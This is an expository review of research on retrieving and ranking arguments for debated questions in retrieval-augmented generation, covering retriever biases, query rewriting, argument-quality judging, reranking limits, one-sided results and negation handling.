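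A document can also benefit from several of these preferences at once. A post like "Pass" is short, and its title puts the question's words at the start. For their hardest test, Fayyaz and colleagues built documents with several such advantages but no answer. One, for the question of who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, gives the title twice and adds that the game received mixed reviews. The competing document names the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of eight sentences taken from an unrelated article about a town in Nigeria.

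The retrievers gave the document with the answer the higher score in 0.4% to 8.0% of cases, while choosing at random would pick it half the time. The best result came from ReasonIR-8B, a 2025 model trained for questions that require reasoning.

This example is a worst case, since few real documents put a fact about a video game in a description of a Nigerian town, and it is defensible to score the text entirely about the game higher. But a long article on city plumbing with one paragraph on bottled water has a milder form of the same problem.

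The choice of document also affected GPT-4o's answers. With the document that contained the correct fact, such as the publisher's name, it answered 93.6% of questions correctly. With the document that lacked the fact, its accuracy fell to about the level it reached with no document. An evaluator can catch such an error on a factual question by checking the answer, but an answer to a debated question may leave out an argument and still read fluently.

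### Do newer embedding models have the same problems?

The dense retrievers in the tests of single preferences date from 2021 to 2023. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev (2026) tested 33 retrievers, including several recent embedding models, on the original Touché data. BM25 had the highest nDCG, 0.442, followed by two methods that also search with BM25 after a language model has added text to the question or the documents. The best embedding models were EmbeddingGemma (0.369) and NV-Embed-v2 (0.362). A small version of Qwen3 Embedding scored 0.238, slightly below the much older DRAGON+.

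General progress in retrieval therefore did not carry over to this task. Across the 14 datasets of the BEIR benchmark, which include Touché, NV-Embed-v2 averaged 0.612 and BM25 averaged 0.427.

BM25's lead depends partly on how the text is indexed. Velev indexed title and body together, while Thakur and colleagues indexed them separately and got a score of 0.367, which EmbeddingGemma matches. Velev also used the original judgements, which penalise systems for finding arguments that the 2020 systems missed. The results don't prove that BM25 would beat the newest models on clean, fully judged data, but they give no reason to think those models have solved the problem.

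Results on ArguAna, another BEIR dataset, suggest that arguments are not inherently difficult for embedding models. Each ArguAna query is a full argument, and the system has to find its counterargument. The embedding model GTE scored 0.720 on this task and BM25 scored 0.397, but GTE scored only 0.216 on Touché. Much of the difference between GTE's scores may be because a long argument resembles another long argument more than it resembles a one-line question.

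The evidence on position is more recent and more thorough. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten embedding models in ten languages, using questions that each depend on one known passage in a document. Earlier tests often confused the effect of an answer's position with the effect of document length, because answers that come late are usually in long documents. *PosIR* separated the two by comparing only documents of similar length.

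Most models did worse when the relevant text came later in a document, and the effect grew with document length. NV-Embed-v2 was an exception, favouring text near the end. Models also generally did worse on longer documents. Qwen3-Embedding-4B had an nDCG of 72 out of 100 on documents of up to 512 tokens, but 51 on those of more than 1,536 tokens.

Training data is a likely cause. Zeng and colleagues point out that in MS MARCO, a set of web questions and passages that many developers use for training, the relevant text mostly comes early. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* adds evidence from inside the models: the 2026 paper describes tests in which researchers rearranged parts of documents and found that early parts had too much influence on the embedding. An essay that opens with the case for a ban and ends with the objections may therefore be hard to find through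 its objections. Shorter passages reduce this risk, and BM25 avoids it because its formula ignores word order. (The order of passages in the generator's context is a separate matter.)

### Can rewriting the question help?

If a short question is a poor match for a long argument, a developer can change the question. Many RAG systems have a language model rephrase it before the search. A method called HyDE has the model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches for real passages with similar embeddings. Query2Doc searches with the question and the imaginary passage together.

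In Velev's results, HyDE greatly raised Contriever's score on Touché, from 0.204 to 0.320, but this was still well below BM25's 0.442. Query2Doc lowered BM25's score to 0.422.

Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested whether such methods weaken the four preferences that Fayyaz and colleagues had found. They tested each preference on six older retrievers, using 200 of the paired documents, which gave 24 combinations of preference and retriever. Simple rephrasing seemed to work best, cutting the average t-value by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02, and the number of combinations with a statistically significant preference from 21 to 13. HyDE achieved a 20% reduction and Query2Doc a 30% reduction. The preference for short texts remained the strongest under every method.

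But a t-value can also fall because the scores are noisier, even if the preference is just as strong. If a retriever scores the short version 0.05 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over 200 pairs, t is 7.1. If rephrasing doubles the standard deviation, t drops to 3.5, although the average difference is still 0.05.

Goyal and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how strongly the scores correlated with each superficial feature. After rephrasing, the correlation with document length was 10% weaker, but the correlation with repetition had more than doubled. The correlation with the answer's position had more than quadrupled, from a low starting point. Much of the 54% reduction therefore came from noise.

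The test that combines the preferences confirms this. Goyal and colleagues ran it on three retrievers and counted how often each gave the higher score to the document with the answer.

| Method | RetroMAE | Contriever | COCO-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Rephrased question | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| HyDE, with extra training on the source document | 2.8% | 5.2% | 26.0% |

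Rephrasing made almost no difference. HyDE helped COCO-DR considerably, but even the best result was far below the 50% expected from choosing at random. That result also required training the language model on the document the search was supposed to find, which is impractical for a large collection.

COCO-DR's results also show that t-values can be misleading. HyDE made this retriever ten times as likely to choose the right document in the combined test, even though it nearly doubled the retriever's average t-value in the separate tests, from 4.09 to 7.66, which looks like a clear deterioration.

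Rewriting queries can also make ordinary searches worse. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) used a language model to rewrite queries from three other datasets. nDCG fell by 9.0% on financial questions and did not change on scientific claims. It rose by 5.1% on questions about COVID-19, but with only 50 questions this gain was barely significant. Scores tended to fall where the new wording shared fewer words with the relevant documents. A system that rewrites questions should therefore probably keep the original as well.

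### Passages that most questions miss

Rewriting the question helps only if some wording of it will find the passage, and for some passages that may rarely be true. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) use the term "blind spots" for relevant items whose embeddings are far from those of the questions that should find them.

One test for a retriever's blind spots uses pairs of linked entries in Wikidata, a database of facts about people, places and things. A church might be linked to Romanesque architecture. The query is then the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on Romanesque architecture, and the retriever has to find the paragraph on the church among about 800 paragraphs, the rest of which have no link to the query. The church's retrieval probability score is the share of its linked queries for which the retriever ranks its paragraph in the top k results.

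With k = 50, Contriever's average score was about 0.11. Random ranking would score 50/800, or about 0.06, so Contriever did not do much better than chance. The task is hard because two paragraphs linked in a database may have little in common. But the misses were partly predictable. For each of eight retrievers, including versions of Qwen3-Embedding and NV-Embed, a simple model could predict an item's score from its embedding alone, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78. So before anyone asks a question, a developer could identify passages that search is likely to miss.

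Taghavi and colleagues used such predictions to expand documents rather than change the query. If a document mentioned something with a low predicted score, they added background text from Wikipedia and indexed the expanded version alongside the original. This raised nDCG for the top ten results, a measure of ranking quality, by an average of 4.5 points out of 100 across eight retrievers and three benchmarks of difficult searches.

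The same idea might help with C3, the argument about failing mains and lead pipes that never mentions bottled water. A line saying the passage is about a ban on bottled water would bring it closer to the question. On Touché, however, titles already gave every post this kind of context, including the one that just read "Pass", and all six retrievers scored higher when Thakur and colleagues removed the titles. Added context makes a passage easier to find whether or not it contains an argument, so a developer would first have to filter out passages without one.

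## Can a system pick out the strongest argument?

Even when every passage in the search results contains a real argument, some arguments are stronger than others, and the system usually has room for only about five passages. Relevance scores don't measure the strength of an argument, so a developer who wants the best ones has to decide what quality means and then add a step that ranks passages by it.

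### Three meanings of "strong"

Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, reviewed 103 datasets of arguments rated for quality. The taxonomy that researchers use most often has three main dimensions:

- Cogency is the quality of the reasoning. The premises should be believable, bear on the conclusion and together give it enough support.
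- Effectiveness is the power to persuade a particular audience. Clear language, a fitting tone, good order, a credible author and emotional appeal all contribute to it.
- Reasonableness is the contribution an argument makes to settling the disagreement. It should be acceptable to the audience, move the issue forward and answer the objections people will raise.

These can rank two arguments differently. Take two versions of C3, the argument about unsafe tap water:

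- Version A: "Some towns still have lead pipes, and replacing them takes years. Families there need bottled water until then, so a national ban would endanger them."
- Version B: "My sister's tap ran brown for a month, and her baby drank bottled water. An exemption for emergencies would not have helped, because the city never declared one."

Version A is more cogent, because Version B's single household is weak evidence for a conclusion about a whole country. Version B is probably more effective with parents, though a water engineer might find A more convincing. B also does better on one part of reasonableness, because it answers the obvious objection that a ban could exempt emergencies. A system told to return the stronger version could justifiably return either one.

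People disagree even when they rate the same dimension. Romberg and colleagues compared three groups of raters on 304 arguments from online debates. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
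| Students new to the task | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Experts and crowd workers together | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The experts' agreement was modest even though they had developed the taxonomy themselves. Romberg and colleagues also calculated that a model that perfectly predicted the experts' average ratings of overall quality would miss the students' average by 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 3. Some of this disagreement must be error, but the study doesn't separate error from real differences of opinion.

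### Scoring arguments one at a time or in pairs

The simplest way to rank arguments is to give each one a score. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues collected about 6,300 short arguments on 11 topics, such as flu vaccination and doping in sport. For each argument, 15 to 17 annotators said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, and the score was the share who said yes. The annotators' average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.1. Their kappa was 0.69 when they identified which side each argument took, so they had evidently read the arguments.

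Toledo and colleagues also showed annotators 14,000 pairs of arguments for the same side and asked them to choose the one that most people would prefer. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.42. Comparing two arguments is easier than scoring one because each gives the other a reference point. However, the result somewhat overstates the advantage of comparing, because the researchers used only pairs whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2, which left out the closest calls.

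The two methods agreed on the stronger argument in 75% of pairs, and in 84% of pairs where the two arguments' scores differed by more than 0.5. Large differences in quality are therefore fairly easy to see, but when the difference is small, which argument is judged stronger depends on the method and the raters.

The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into a ranking. It gives each argument i a strength γᵢ, a positive number, and assumes that the probability of i beating j is

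P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose 15 people compare each pair of the three arguments against banning bottled water. C3 beats C2 by 10 votes to 5, C2 beats C1 (the argument about free choice) by 10 to 5, and C3 beats C1 by 12 to 3. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make these results most likely. Strengths of 4 for C3, 2 for C2 and 1 for C1 fit exactly:

- C3 against C2: 4/(4 + 2) = 67%, or 10 of 15 votes
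- C2 against C1: 2/(2 + 1) = 67%, or 10 of 15 votes
- C3 against C1: 4/(4 + 1) = 80%, or 12 of 15 votes

If nobody had compared C3 with C1, the model would still have predicted 80% from the other two results. Not having to compare every pair saves a lot of work, because 50 passages form 1,225 pairs.

The model ranks all arguments on a single scale from weak to strong, so it can't represent a circle of preferences. If C1 beat C2, C2 beat C3 and C3 beat C1, each by 10 to 5, the model would give all three the same strength. Such circles seem to be rare. Toledo and colleagues checked 892 sets of three arguments and found the preferences consistent in 96.2% of them.

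### How well do language models match human judges?

Human comparisons are too slow and expensive for a system that has to answer new questions. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open models as replacements for human judges. They used 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, from which crowd workers had already compared 13,952 pairs on each of the three dimensions. Each model answered "A", "B" or "Tie" for every pair in three separate runs, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the majority answers into a ranking.

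The table compares the best setup with two ways of answering that ignore the arguments. The figures are averages over the three dimensions, and the last column is Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

| Method | Same answer as the crowd worker | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, shown three examples | 52.9% | 0.48 |
| Always answering "A" | 46.9% | 0.12 |
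| Answering at random | 35.8% | −0.01 |

On single pairs, the best model beat a constant answer by only six percentage points. The ranking is more useful because combining many comparisons cancels out some of the errors. Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.49 for this model, which they describe as moderate agreement, but their kappas are not on the usual scale. They report values of 0.41 to 0.44 for always answering "A", while the standard formula gives a constant answer a kappa of 0.

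Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so there is no way to tell how often a second person would have agreed. The best setup gave the same answers in all three runs, but that doesn't show the answers were accurate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was just as consistent, and its correlation with the human ranking was at most 0.26.

Judging an argument's quality seems to be harder for language models than other tasks involving arguments. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 46 tasks from 33 datasets. The best model, GPT-4.1, had an average F1 of 0.48 on judging quality, 0.60 on finding arguments and their parts in a text, and 0.66 on tasks such as identifying an argument's side or matching it to a key point. Larger models were generally better, but size helped least with judging quality. These averages are only roughly comparable, because some tasks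 have two possible answers and others have six or more. The ratings are also noisy, so even an excellent judge could not score near 1. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

Earlier results were more encouraging for short arguments. Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2024), in *ConQRet*, gave GPT-4o definitions of 15 aspects of quality and had it rate 320 debate arguments already rated by experts. Its agreement with the experts (alpha) was 0.48 for overall quality, compared with 0.43 for crowd workers. (This is higher than the 0.18 in the table above for largely the same arguments, probably because it compares combined ratings instead of each person's separately.) The model's advantage was larger for effectiveness (0.47 against 0.13). But its ratings changed considerably with the order in which the prompt listed the aspects, so Dhole and colleagues averaged the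 ratings over three orders.

Dhole and colleagues also built a benchmark of long arguments from ProCon.org, together with the web pages those arguments cite. When GPT-4o rated an argument without considering its sources, its agreement with human annotators (alpha) was 0.18. Combining several runs raised this to 0.34, and having the model rate each source as well raised it to 0.46. They concluded that prompted models could not yet judge overall quality reliably.

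### Ranking arguments by how they withstand attack

Rating an argument by itself, or against one rival, ignores the rest of the debate. *GRASP*, a method by Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), ranks arguments by how well they withstand the others. A language model first scores, for every ordered pair, how strongly one argument attacks the other, from 0 to 1. If an argument attacks one of C3's attackers, it counts as a defender of C3. The score of each argument is then

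score = (1 + β × defence) / (1 + α × attack)

Here "attack" is the sum of the attackers' scores, each multiplied by the strength of its attack, and "defence" is the same sum for the defenders. All scores start at 1, and the program repeats the calculation until they stop changing. Misra and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.6.

Suppose the collection contains a reply to C3, "A ban could exempt towns with unsafe water", and an answer to that reply, "Towns often discover contamination only after people have drunk the water." Both attacks have full strength. Nothing attacks the answer, so it keeps a score of 1. The reply gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and C3 gets (1 + 0.6 × 1)/(1 + 0.5) = 1.07, the highest score of the three.

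If the search misses the answer, the reply's score rises to 1 and C3's score falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The missing passage lowers C3's score even though C3 itself has not changed.

To test GRASP, Misra and colleagues generated 7,000 arguments in 300 debates and had six language models judge them. When the judges ranked the arguments directly, two judges put a given pair in the same order about two thirds of the time. With GRASP, this rose to 81%. Giving the judges a definition of the desired quality before they ranked directly did not solve the problem, and it made agreement much worse in debates with alternating turns.

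In a debate about whether police should need a warrant for searches, five judges placed the same argument first under GRASP and the sixth placed it second. In the direct rankings, its place ranged from 5th to 20th. But agreement was weaker at the top of the lists, the part that matters most when only a few passages reach the generator. On average, two judges' top threes shared only about half their arguments under GRASP and about 40% under direct ranking.

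Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are right. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) studied six models as judges of replies in simulated debates. Models from the same family agreed strongly, but their consensus did not reliably match the official evaluation. The gap was largest for "Quality", the criterion that concerns truth and evidence. GRASP's scores are only weakly related to how convincing people find an argument. Misra and colleagues present this as desirable because the method is meant to measure robustness, not persuasiveness, but they acknowledge that they have done little to validate the method with people.

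Two practical problems remain. An argument without attackers keeps a score of 1, so a post containing only "Pass" would outrank an attacked argument that has no defenders. The system also needs 2,450 judgements for 50 candidate passages, one for each ordered pair, before it can answer a question.

### A reranker can only promote what the search has found

All these methods reorder a list of candidates. *LUCid*, a 2026 paper on personalisation, states the resulting limit formally. If Zₖ is the set of k candidates that the retriever found, Zₘ the m candidates that the reranker keeps, and R the set of all relevant items in the collection, then

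|R ∩ Zₘ| ≤ |R ∩ Zₖ|

because every item in Zₘ is also in Zₖ. In words, reranking can't increase the number of relevant items. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) gives an extreme case from film recommendation, where the first search put only 2.95% of the relevant items among its 100 candidates. The average nDCG of any reranker on that list can't exceed 0.0295, even if its judgement is perfect.

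In the ten-passage example, C3 ranks tenth. If the system reranks only the top five passages, it never considers C3, however highly a judge would have rated it. If it then passes all five to the generator, reranking changes only their order. To change which passages reach the generator, the system has to rerank more passages than it passes on, and to include C3 here, it has to rerank all ten.

Systems often rerank about 100 candidates. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model works through the list in overlapping groups. Even 100 candidates can be too few when a text expresses its position indirectly. *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that involved searching for social media posts that imply a stance on a geopolitical conflict without stating it. The paper's specially trained retriever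 put 34.4% of the relevant posts in its first 100 results. Reranking raised the share in the first ten from 14.8% to 17.9% but left the share in the first 100 unchanged.

The models recognise such texts much better than the retrievers find them. This test is part of *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark designed to measure that gap. On a related set of mathematics problems, an embedding model had an nDCG of 0.20, while GPT-5.2 reached 0.84 when it reranked a pool of candidates. C3 poses a similar problem, because a language model that read the passage would easily see that it bears on a ban.

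The instructions given to the system also matter. Abdalla and colleagues found that a language model told to rank by relevance tends to favour texts on the same topic, so a developer who wants strong arguments has to ask for them explicitly. Naming a side gave mixed results in Dhole and colleagues' tests. With general instructions, 25% of the top ten pages were pages ProCon.org cites for the "pro" side. Asking for support for that side raised the share to 33%, but doing the same for the "con" side lowered its share slightly, from 29.3% to 28.6%.

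### Is there a strongest argument to find?

One can object that searching for the strongest argument is misguided, because an argument's strength depends on who is listening and what others can say in reply. There is considerable evidence for this. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read pairs of legal arguments for the same side and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Language models acting as judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither expert rated them lowest.

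A more persuasive argument can also be rated lower in quality. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuaded more when defending positions they already favoured. Yet a GPT-5 model rated their arguments clearer and more relevant when they argued against those positions. Rankings can also depend on replies, and the GRASP example shows that a single missing passage can reverse a ranking.

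Without picking out the strongest argument, a system can still remove passages that contain no argument and keep the best version when several passages make the same one. Raters agree fairly well when the difference in quality is large, and every retriever did better after Thakur and colleagues cleaned the Touché data. The ArgBench averages also suggest that models are better at finding and matching arguments than at rating them.

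Even this limited task is error-prone. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of only 0.44 when it sorted pairs of arguments into four levels of similarity, so it would sometimes merge different arguments or miss a repeat. A strict filter might also discard version B above as an anecdote, although it contains a reply that version A lacks. Quality scores are therefore safer for choosing between versions of one argument than for deleting an argument that has no other version.

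In the ten-passage example, removing the repeats and the empty remark leaves six passages, one for each argument. If the system can return only five passages, it has to make one difficult judgement about strength, which is choosing the argument to leave out. If it can return six, it doesn't have to make any.

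## Why do the top results favour one side?

A system can compare the arguments on each side only if its search finds both sides, and often it doesn't. The largest test of this is BERDS, Chen and Choi's benchmark of debated questions. The questions come from the debate site Kialo, surveys of American public opinion, and ArguAna's pairs of opposed arguments. Most questions have one perspective for and one against.

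### How often do five passages cover every perspective?

Chen and Choi tested five retrievers on three collections. The first two were Wikipedia (22 million passages) and a snapshot of the web (906 million). The third was different for each question and held about 4,500 passages from Google's top-ranked pages. DPR, Contriever and NV-Embed-v2 are dense retrievers, while TART reranks Contriever's first 100 results. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top five passages contained every listed perspective (MRecall), averaged over the three sources of questions.

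| Retriever | Wikipedia | Web snapshot | Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 8.2 | 24.7 | 21.6 |
| DPR | 6.2 | 3.9 | not reported |
| Contriever | 14.4 | 30.6 | 26.4 |
| TART | 15.4 | 36.0 | 27.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 17.9 | 39.5 | 35.4 |

Even the best combination missed at least one perspective on about 60% of questions. Irrelevant passages were only part of the problem, since 67% of the passages it returned contained at least one perspective. Lengthening the list from five passages to ten raised the share of questions with every perspective covered from 39.5% to 55.5%.

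Chen and Choi pooled the first 100 results from each retriever except NV-Embed-v2. The pool contained all perspectives for 89% of questions on the web snapshot, 81% on the Google results and 63% on Wikipedia. So on the web snapshot, most failures occurred because retrievers didn't select documents that were available. A better retriever would help less on Wikipedia, which is a poorer source of opinions.

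The pool figures are probably somewhat too high, because the automatic judge's false positives add up over hundreds of passages. But a modest correction would not close the gap between 39.5% and 89%. The missing perspectives were also often fairly near the top. When Contriever's first 100 results on the web snapshot covered every perspective, the first 18 or so were enough on average.

### The wording of the question affects the lean

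When the top five passages contained only one of two sides, it was usually the supporting side, whichever retriever Chen and Choi used. Zhao and colleagues ruled out an excess of supporting text as the explanation by searching a set of short claims with equal numbers for and against. Their queries named a topic but no side, as a writer's query might when looking for material against a proposal. The top result of a successful search was a supporting claim 58.5% of the time on average across six retrievers, ranging from 55.5% for DPR to 66.1% for Contriever.

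A likely reason is that a yes-or-no question nearly repeats the supporters' claim, while opponents write about other things, such as free choice. If so, a query that states the opponents' position should shift the results towards their side.

Chen and Choi tested this by searching with a statement of one side, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good", and then with its opposite. They measured the lean of the results as

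Δ = (p − n) / p

where p and n are the percentages of passages that contain the supporting and the opposing perspective. Three supporting passages and one opposing passage give Δ = 0.67. One supporting and three opposing give −2, so the scale is not symmetrical. On Wikipedia, the supporting statement raised Δ and the opposing statement lowered it for every retriever. The other collections showed the same pattern, except with DPR on the web snapshot.

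A user's wording can reveal a side even when the user doesn't state one openly. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 3,723 pairs of questions about news stories. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning question about the same aspect of a story. In one pair, the left-leaning question was whether a higher minimum wage was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning question was whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. The collection had about 17,000 articles, balanced between left and right.

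All six retrievers, including BM25, returned articles that leaned towards the side of the question. Tang and colleagues defined the lean of a list as the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the length of the list. The lists for the two questions in a pair differed in lean by only 0.023 to 0.045 on average, out of a possible 2. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in a list of ten changes the lean by 0.2, so a gap of 0.045 amounts to one replaced article in every four or five pairs of questions.

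Some of this shift may be legitimate, because a good search should respond to differences in the facts a question mentions. One minimum-wage question is about people lifted from poverty, and the other is about jobs lost. A statistical adjustment for partisan vocabulary left most of the gap in the artificial pairs. On real questions from Reddit, the same adjustment reduced the gap to a level consistent with chance for two of the five dense retrievers.

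Leans of this size can't explain most of the gaps in BERDS. Each question from ArguAna has exactly two perspectives, and 70% of the passages that NV-Embed-v2 found for these questions on the web snapshot contained at least one. If every passage independently had a 70% chance of taking a side, and each side were equally likely, five passages would include both sides 77% of the time. A 58.5% lean to the supporting side would lower that only to 75%, but the actual figure was 44%.

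The passages in a list are evidently not independent. Because they all resemble the same query, they tend to resemble one another and may well favour the same side. Relevant passages are also easier to find for some questions than for others, which lowers the figure too.

### Does it help to ask for a side?

Asking for arguments against a proposal does not reliably exclude arguments for it. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested queries that combined a claim with an instruction to find arguments supporting or attacking it. Of the texts that Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned, 39.7% were about the right claim but took the wrong side. If each claim had equal numbers of arguments for and against, a retriever that ignored the instruction would be wrong about half the time, so the instruction had only a modest effect.

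Sparacino and colleagues deleted words from the query one at a time and measured how the similarity scores changed. If a query asks for attacking arguments, deleting "attacking" should raise the score of a supporting text, but deleting such words raised the scores of wrong-side texts by only 0.036 on average. The subject of the claim affected the scores far more than the requested side did.

Extra training cut the model's rate of wrong-side results from 39.7% to 2% on unseen texts from the same dataset. Each training example contained a query and two arguments about the same claim, one on each side, and the model learned to score the one on the requested side higher.

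But the trained models sometimes matched the side of an argument at the expense of its topic, which Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. For example, a search for arguments against banning bottled water might return an argument against banning cars. On a set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results with the right side but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for the Qwen model and from 7.5% to 22.6% for Instructor-XL, an older model. More varied training examples, including arguments that a language model had rewritten to take the opposite side, reduced this problem in sufficiently powerful models.

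A standard reranker did not solve the problem either. It lowered the untrained model's rate of wrong-side results only from 39.7% to 38.5%. When Sparacino and colleagues applied the same reranker to the trained model's results, the rate rose from 2% to 35.3%. A developer who trains a retriever to distinguish sides therefore has to check that reranking doesn't undo the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues tried a cheaper method that needs no training. If q is the embedding of the whole query and p is the embedding of the words that name the side, the system searches with

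q′ = q − (q · p / ‖p‖²) p

They describe this as emphasising the perspective, but the formula removes the part of the query that points in the same direction as p. Across six tasks, the share of queries with the right text in the first five results rose from 44.3% to 46.0%, and to 46.4% when they also adjusted the documents' embeddings.

Even this small gain may affect what the generator writes. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write essays for an assigned side and measured the correlation between the sentiment of the essay and that of the assignment. The correlation was 0.16 without documents, −0.02 with documents from an ordinary search and 0.21 with documents from the adjusted search. The ordinary search seems to have made the results worse than using no documents, by supplying texts for the wrong side, but the test had only 30 examples and a crude measure of sentiment.

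### Opposed sentences with similar embeddings

Two opposed claims may differ by a single word, which often has little effect on an embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that are identical except for the words "very well". The cosine similarity of their embeddings is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences reverses its meaning, yet the similarity rises to 0.98.

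Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, also found that changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a medical instruction left the cosine similarity between the two versions at 0.96. A reversal can easily score higher than a faithful paraphrase because it usually changes only a word or two, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word.

Embeddings still contain some information about negation. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original sentence. In the best two of nine embedding setups, a paraphrase scored higher than a reversal between 79% and 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study had only ten pairs in each condition, so these figures are rough.

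A much larger test uses NevIR, a benchmark of paired documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair has two questions, one for each document, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ranking succeeds 25% of the time. A model that ignores negation ranks the same document first both times and scores 0%, so a score well below 25% is a sign that negation has little effect on the ranking. The table shows some of the results on 1,380 pairs from *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025).

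| Type of model | Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Dense retriever | DPR | 6.5% |
| Dense retriever | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Dense retriever (best) | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Reranker | MonoT5-3B | 50.6% |
| Reranker (best) | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2% |
| Language model that ranks a list | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Language model that ranks a list (best) | o3-mini | 77.3% |

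Models that process the question and the document together did much better than most dense retrievers, which must compress each document before they receive the question. People score 100%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Training on negation can damage ordinary search. van den Elsen and colleagues raised one dense retriever's score on NevIR to 50.1%, but it then scored only 0.06 on ordinary web questions (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, counting only the first ten). The version of the model that did best on both tasks together scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on the web questions. For most types of model, training on negation also failed to carry over to queries that exclude something, such as a question about Dutch flowers other than tulips.

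Poor handling of negation helps explain why a request for one side returns the other, but not why the results lean towards supporters. A retriever that ignored "not" would find "Bottled water should not be banned" as easily as "Bottled water should be banned". The lean seems to arise because opponents rarely just add "not" to the claim, so their texts tend to resemble the question less.

### Is the fault in the question or in the documents?

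When a search misses a relevant document, the problem could be in the query's embedding or the document's. *MULTI3IR* (Song, Kim and Kim, 2026) separated these possibilities by changing the query while keeping the document embeddings fixed. Its benchmark has about 105,000 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with an average of five perspectives per question. These perspectives are subquestions rather than sides. For "Why are so few foods blue?", one perspective is why blue pigments are rare in nature and another is how people react to blue food.

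Song and colleagues first searched with the original question and checked whether the results included a supporting document for each perspective. Most of the results concentrated on one perspective. They then searched with a description of each perspective in turn and merged the results. The share of perspectives with a supporting document in the first ten results rose from 22–29% to 44–57%, depending on the model. Both searches used the same document embeddings, so the embedding of the question caused much of the problem.

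These systems give each question a single embedding, which can't be close to all the relevant documents if they are far apart. If the documents for five perspectives pointed in five directions at right angles, an embedding equally close to all five would have a cosine similarity of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each. Moving it towards one direction would move it away from the others. Consistent with this, one model's first 100 results covered 70% of perspectives for the quarter of questions whose documents were most alike, but 29% for the quarter whose documents were most scattered.

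The comparison favours the perspective descriptions, because Song and colleagues collected the supporting documents by searching with those same descriptions. Even with this advantage, searching with the descriptions left about half the perspectives without a supporting document in the first ten results.

Their remedy, SPIN, gives each question five embeddings. It adds one of five learned vectors to the model's internal representation of the question, halfway through the network, and searches with each of the resulting embeddings. Training adjusts only these vectors, so that every perspective is close to at least one embedding. If c₁ to c₅ are the estimated chances that each embedding covers a perspective, the chance that at least one does is

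1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)(1 − c₄)(1 − c₅)

With a chance of 0.3 for each, the result is 0.83. SPIN covered 34% to 38% of perspectives in the first ten results, while queries from a specially trained language model covered only 22% to 26%. It also improved coverage by 9 to 12 percentage points on data from Zhao and colleagues and by 1 to 20 points on BERDS, although it had not trained on either. (These BERDS figures use a different measure from the table above.)

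A system has no list of perspectives to search with when it gets a new question, but a language model can suggest some. When Chen and Choi searched with viewpoints written by GPT-4, coverage improved in six of eight combinations of retriever and collection. With Contriever, the share of fully covered questions rose from 30.6% to 33.7% on the web snapshot but fell from 26.4% to 24.8% on the Google results. DPR's already low score on the web snapshot fell by almost half.

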